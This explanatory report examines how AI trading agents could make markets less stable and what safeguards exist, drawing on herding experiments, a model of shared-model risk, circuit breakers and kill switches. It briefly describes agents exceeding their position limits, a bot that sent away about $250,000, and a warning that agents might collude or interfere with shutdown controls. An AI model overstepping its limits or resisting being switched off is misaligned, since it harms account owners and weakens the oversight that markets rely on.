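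In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues used a classic experiment in which human traders tend to create bubbles and crashes. They tested markets with one model and with several competing models. According to Hansen and Lee, the models usually priced the asset close to its true value. The full paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), concludes that models can't stand in for people.

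This is mildly reassuring about bubbles, but the traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate the asset's value. Real investors have to estimate it from uncertain news, which leaves much more room for shared mistakes. Hansen and Lee also describe a price-forecasting experiment in which models produced steadier prices than people did, but the result depended on the prompt and the randomness setting.

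Wang and Saxena measured how three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded a single position, then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. When enough agents did this at once, the simulated price crashed. In a separate test without fake news, agents that sold as prices fell nearly doubled the size of a crash already under way.

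These agents added to the feedback loop seen in earlier crashes. The size of the effect depends on how much of the market the agents make up, which a simulation's designers choose, and on when the agents trade. Wang and Saxena's agents sold their whole positions in single orders within one decision cycle, whereas agents that acted at different times would give buyers longer to respond.

### How much could similar trades move a price?

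Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. Suppose 150,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 of the same large company's shares on one day, with purchases and sales equally likely. The typical imbalance between purchases and sales is:

$150 million × √((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

The table applies the price-impact rule from Wang's backtests to a stock that trades $1 billion a day and typically moves 1.5%. The rule is only a rough guide for the large orders in the lower rows.

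| Correlation between agents' trades | Typical imbalance | Approximate effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.4 million | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | $15 million | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | $47 million | 0.33% |
| 0.48 | $104 million | 0.48% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two agents, makes the imbalance almost 40 times as large. The price effect is still smaller than an ordinary day's movement, so agents of this size are unlikely to destabilise the largest stocks by themselves. A small company's shares are more vulnerable. If $5 million of its shares change hands each day and the price typically moves 4% a day, an imbalance of $1 million would move the price by about 1.8%.

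A price move caused by agents can be harmless. If they all buy because a company has won a valuable contract, the price may reach the right level sooner. A better sign of instability is a sharp move that soon reverses without any new information.

### A shared model as a common weakness

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of this risk. The theory treats a shared model as an exposure that firms can't diversify away by running more agents. Lee also worked on the herding experiments.

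Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and there are almost never more than 25 failures. If all the faults come from one shared model, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but only the shared fault could overwhelm a market. A firm that looked only at its own agent would see the same 1% risk either way.

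In the theory, failures can also spread from one agent to another. As with falling prices, the spread keeps growing only if each failure causes more than one further failure on average. Agents that rely more on one another under stress can fail together even if they have no fault in common. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that models don't copy others much by default. That would limit this kind of spread, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from sharing a model.

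Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are only illustrative and that fitting the theory to market data remains an open problem. They explain how a shared model could threaten a financial system, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

### What would settle the question?

Central banks have begun their own experiments. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos*, in which two of its Innovation Hub centres are working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that use language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Breeden describes it as a way to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. BIS has promised a working prototype and a report but has not announced any findings.

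Simulations can identify possible causes, but measuring how strongly agents' trades are correlated in practice requires live data. Ren and colleagues identify several open questions, including how a supervisor could examine many agents at once.

An exchange or broker that knew which accounts belonged to agents could measure, at a basic level, whether they trade alike without much difficulty. Suppose 100 agents trade a stock each day and are equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, between 40 and 60 of them will be buyers on about 95% of days. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.1, that range widens to roughly 18 to 82. A few months of records could reveal a difference that large.

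To find the cause, researchers would need to know which model and version each agent used, what information it received before each trade, and what its owner had told it to do. They would also need records of human trades in the same market, since a crowd of agents may be no worse than the human crowd it replaces.

The most convincing test would assign models to agents at random and give every agent the same data and the same kinds of instructions. If agents with the same model then traded more alike than agents with different models, the model would be the likely cause. DXAP's records can't be used for this comparison because nearly all its active agents used the same model and nobody had assigned the models at random.

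Hansen and Lee cite research that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' use of the chatbot affects their trading. A similar study could check whether accounts that use one company's model stop trading alike when the service fails, or change direction together when the company releases a new version. Researchers could then track prices over the next few hours to see whether the agents had moved them towards a lasting value or caused a swing that soon reversed.

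## What safeguards exist, and what can they stop?

Markets already have several layers of protection against faulty trading programs. Account limits cap what one agent can lose, brokers check orders before sending them, kill switches stop a malfunctioning program, and exchanges pause trading after large price moves. These controls work best against orders that are far too large or too frequent. They do much less to stop normal-sized orders that are unwise or that thousands of agents send at once.

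### Limits on positions and losses

A position limit caps how much of one asset an account can hold. If a $10,000 account has a limit of $2,000 per asset, an agent that misreads a headline can put at most a fifth of the money into the wrong stock. A loss limit stops the agent from trading, or closes its positions, once it has lost a set amount.

Position limits have to be built into software that the agent can't override. Agents in *LiveMACE* had written position limits but exceeded them because of arithmetic errors.

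A fixed dollar limit doesn't account for how risky each asset is, and neither did DXAP's agents when they chose their leverage. One alternative is to size each position so that a typical day's move changes its value by the same dollar amount. If that amount is $50, an agent could hold about $3,300 of an asset that typically moves 1.5% a day, but only about $580 of one that moves 8.6%.

Loss limits often rely on stop orders, like the fixed stop that improved results in tests on DXAP's records. Once the price falls to $98, a stop set there usually becomes an order to sell at the best available price. If bad news takes the stock from $99 to $90 overnight, the owner gets about $90 a share.

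Loss limits can also make a crash worse. If thousands of accounts sell after the same fall, they create the feedback loop that portfolio insurance created in 1987. A limit that only blocks new purchases avoids this, but leaves the owner holding the falling asset. Position limits can also fail when many agents buy the same asset, because 1,500 agents can each stay within a $2,000 limit and together put $3 million into one small token.

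### Checks before an order reaches the market

In the US, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must keep direct control of the checks, so a customer can't bypass them to trade faster.

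The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard for investment firms that use trading algorithms. Ren and colleagues note that it also requires testing before deployment, monitoring in real time and records of what the algorithm did. These are its main controls on live orders:

| Control | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Price collars | An order far from the market price |
| Maximum order value and volume | A typing mistake |
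| Limit on the number of messages | A program that floods an exchange with orders |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a person restarts the strategy | A program stuck in a loop |
| Alerts to staff within five seconds | A problem that the automatic checks missed |

A limit on Knight Capital's total position would have stopped its mistaken trading, but limits on single orders would not have, because its trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Alerts are useful only if staff act on them in time. In 2022, Citigroup's staff took too long to escalate alerts while the firm was mistakenly selling about $8 million of shares every five seconds.

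None of these checks covers an agent's reason for trading. An order for $10,000 of shares looks the same to the broker whether the agent acted on a genuine headline, a fake one or an illegal tip.

Language models also make testing before deployment less informative, because the vendor may change the model after the test. A firm can avoid this by paying for a fixed version or running an open-weight model itself, but that doesn't make the agent's decisions repeatable.

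RTS 6 applies to firms, not to people trading their own savings. The market access rule covers a private user's agent indirectly, because the user's broker has to check the agent's orders. But the check is mainly meant to protect the broker and the market, so an order that puts all of the account's cash into one failing company can pass.

### Kill switches and human approval

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. This keeps a program from making more bad trades but doesn't undo the ones it has already made. An agent with a 5× leveraged position still has that position after the shutdown, and cancelling every order also cancels any stop-loss order protecting it. Whoever triggers the shutdown therefore needs a plan for managing the account's open positions.

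Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the switch. Having the broker revoke the agent's access is safer than relying on an "off" setting in the agent's own software. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) calls for robust access controls and monitoring because agents may act in ways their developers and users did not intend. It also recommends rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

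A person could also approve every trade. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that relying on a human for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Whether it is realistic depends on who approves the trades, as DX Terminal Pro shows. Its 3,505 accounts made about 300,000 transactions in three weeks, or roughly four per account per day. An owner could check four trades a day, although not promptly at night. A central team spending ten seconds on each trade would need more than 800 hours, or about seven people working full time for the three weeks. Ten seconds is also barely enough to read an order, and Citigroup's trader approved a disastrous one even after seeing a long list of warnings.

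### Pauses in trading

Circuit breakers act on prices, so they work without anyone knowing which program caused a fall. These are the main US thresholds during normal trading hours:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All US stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15-minute pause |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
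| A large company's shares reach a limit 5% from their average price over the last five minutes, and stay there for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses for five minutes |

The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply after 15:25, and smaller companies have wider limits. European exchanges set their own thresholds.

A pause in trading gives buyers time to find out what has happened and arrange money. It could also help agents that have all believed a fake headline, provided someone corrects the headline before trading restarts. Otherwise, the agents may resume selling.

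Circuit breakers can miss a crisis that doesn't move the whole index. When quantitative funds suffered losses in August 2007, the S&P 500 rose slightly, so no threshold based on it would have helped them. Trading pauses in individual stocks can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US markets had 1,278 such pauses in 471 stocks and funds. A fund is hard to price when some of the shares it owns aren't trading, so the pauses made it harder for buyers to correct fund prices that had fallen too far.

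A more basic objection to trading pauses is that traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the pause more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the best-known example is from China in January 2016. China's rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the index reached the 7% threshold about six minutes after trading resumed. The same thing happened even faster three days later, and China suspended the rule.

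The two thresholds were so close together that the index might have reached the second one anyway. If prices move at random with a volatility of 4% a day, an index that is down 5% in the early afternoon has about a 40% chance of reaching a 7% loss before the close, but only about a one in 600 chance of doing so within six minutes. The speed of the fall is therefore good evidence that something unusual happened, though part of the cause may have been selling that built up during the pause.

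The US evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached the 13% threshold. The exchanges' own review concluded that the pauses had worked as intended. However, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a theoretical study by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, predicts a magnet effect when traders know the threshold. This evidence suggests that thresholds should be well apart and that a magnet effect is possible even with a good design. Agents could strengthen the effect if their prompts show how close the market is to a pause, but nobody has tested this in a live market.

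### Markets that never close

Cryptocurrency markets have no common circuit breaker. They trade day and night on many exchanges in different countries, so if one exchange pauses, traders can sell on the others. Leveraged customers of the paused exchange may be unable to close their positions while the price keeps falling elsewhere.

Many exchanges rely on automatic deleveraging as a last resort. When an exchange can't find buyers for a liquidated position, it closes profitable positions on the other side. Several exchanges did this during the crash of October 2025. Deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent but can hurt careful traders. Someone who owns $10,000 of bitcoin on one exchange and has bet $10,000 against it on another is protected from a fall in its price. If the second exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, the trader is exposed to the rest of the fall.

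Mistakes are also harder to reverse on a public blockchain, where usually nobody can cancel a completed transfer. US stock exchanges, by contrast, cancelled thousands of absurd trades after the 2010 flash crash. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which in February 2026 sent a stranger everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account, instead of a small tip. An OpenAI employee had set it up days earlier with $50,000 and the instruction to "make no mistakes". A cap on the size of each transfer would have limited the loss more effectively than that instruction.

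### Where supervisors stand

According to Ren and colleagues, SR 26-2, which replaced the standard US banking guidance on model risk in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, describing both as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks therefore have less guidance on how to validate an agent before it trades, though their agents are still subject to trading rules such as the market access rule. In Europe, ESMA's February briefing keeps firms responsible for algorithms they buy from others and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI.

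The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee told MPs in October 2025 that AI posed no systemic risk for the time being. Hall said the Bank would tend to raise any problem it found with the firms first and then with regulators. MPs on the Treasury Committee thought the authorities were too passive. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

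Breeden went further in her June speech, asking whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity as well as collude and amplify volatility, Jakubowski reports.

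In its November record, the FPC is more cautious about intervention. It says measures should be proportionate and aim to contain disruption and keep critical services running rather than prevent every incident. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across major economies, has produced 12 practices for responsible use of AI. Business Quarter says they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These are mostly internal to each firm, so they may do little about agents at different firms that all sell at once.

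### Old rules, new controls or less dependence?

According to the Reuters journalist Seers, the Bank long held that existing rules were enough. There is a good case for this view. Knight and Citigroup lacked basic controls that would have worked whether a person, a simple program or a language model had sent the orders. Rules that don't depend on the technology also don't need rewriting with every new model. But each firm can comply with such rules while the market as a whole becomes more fragile, because no firm can see how many others use the same model.

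System-wide controls address that weakness, but a halt stops buyers as well as sellers, and a false alarm would leave people unable to trade. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require regulators to know which orders came from them. EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind a trade, but not any language model it uses. Stopping the agents could also backfire if they were doing most of the buying at the time.

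Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting dependence on any one model in advance. In their theory, monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. That conclusion follows partly from their assumption that a review can't stop the harmful action in time. Their argument fits a blockchain transfer better than a purchase of shares, which the owner can usually resell at some cost.

Spreading agents across several models makes failures smaller but more frequent. Suppose 1,000 agents share a model that has a serious fault on 1% of days. If they were instead split evenly among four such models with independent faults, at least 250 agents would fail on about 4% of days. All 1,000 would almost never fail together. Firms would also have to test and pay for more models, some worse than their first choice.

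Using different models does less to reduce shared misjudgements. Begin and colleagues found that agents' errors were less correlated across model families than among copies of one model, but in a large group of agents, mixing families reduces the typical size of the average error by only about 23%. Different models may also depend on the same infrastructure. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* reports that three cloud providers account for 73% of AI infrastructure across financial firms.

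The UK's critical third parties regime provides a legal route to supervising such suppliers. Bruce reports that in April the government expected to choose the first companies for it during 2026. The Bank of England says the regime would only partly address the risks from frontier AI. From 18 March 2027, regulated firms will also have to report which outside suppliers they depend on. Such reporting is much less burdensome than restricting firms' choice of model, and regulators would need the information to set a sensible restriction.

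The strongest case is for enforcing existing controls, because past failures show exactly which ones were missing. Limits on shared models make most sense for services that the financial system can't do without. A kill switch aimed only at AI has less support, at least until regulators can identify the agents and estimate how stopping them would affect prices.

### Who pays when a user's agent makes a mistake?

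Customers usually bear the risk when an AI agent trades for them. Finder reviewed the published terms of five US platforms that offer AI trading agents (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood states in its terms that customers assume all risk for their agents' trades and that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents they connect. Public makes customers responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them and for checking the instructions before they switch the agent on.

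The platforms offer some protection. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade. If a customer puts $1,000 in that account and keeps $20,000 elsewhere, the agent can lose only the $1,000, provided it can't borrow. The separate account is the better safeguard because the notification arrives only after the trade is complete. Robinhood's support staff can also compare an instruction with what the agent did, which may help explain a mistake but doesn't entitle the customer to compensation.

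US investor protection insurance doesn't cover these losses either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets are missing. If an agent buys $5,000 of stock that falls in value to $1,000, no assets are missing, because the customer still owns the shares.

This puts private users in much the same position as firms under ESMA's briefing, since whoever uses the algorithm is responsible for it. But private users don't have a firm's risk staff, and they usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, which a firm can negotiate. Business Quarter reports that the FPC sees accountability, liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved. Institutions will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Some institutions have restricted outside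 agents' access to customer accounts.

Regulators' warnings to the public have mostly been about fraud. The CFTC's 2024 advisory *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* warned against promises of high or guaranteed returns. The same year, the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Such warnings and fines don't help a customer whose agent works as advertised and still loses money. EU rules offer a possible model. Since 2018, firms that sell CFDs there have had to publish the percentage of retail accounts that lose money. Brokers could easily calculate the same figure for accounts run by agents.
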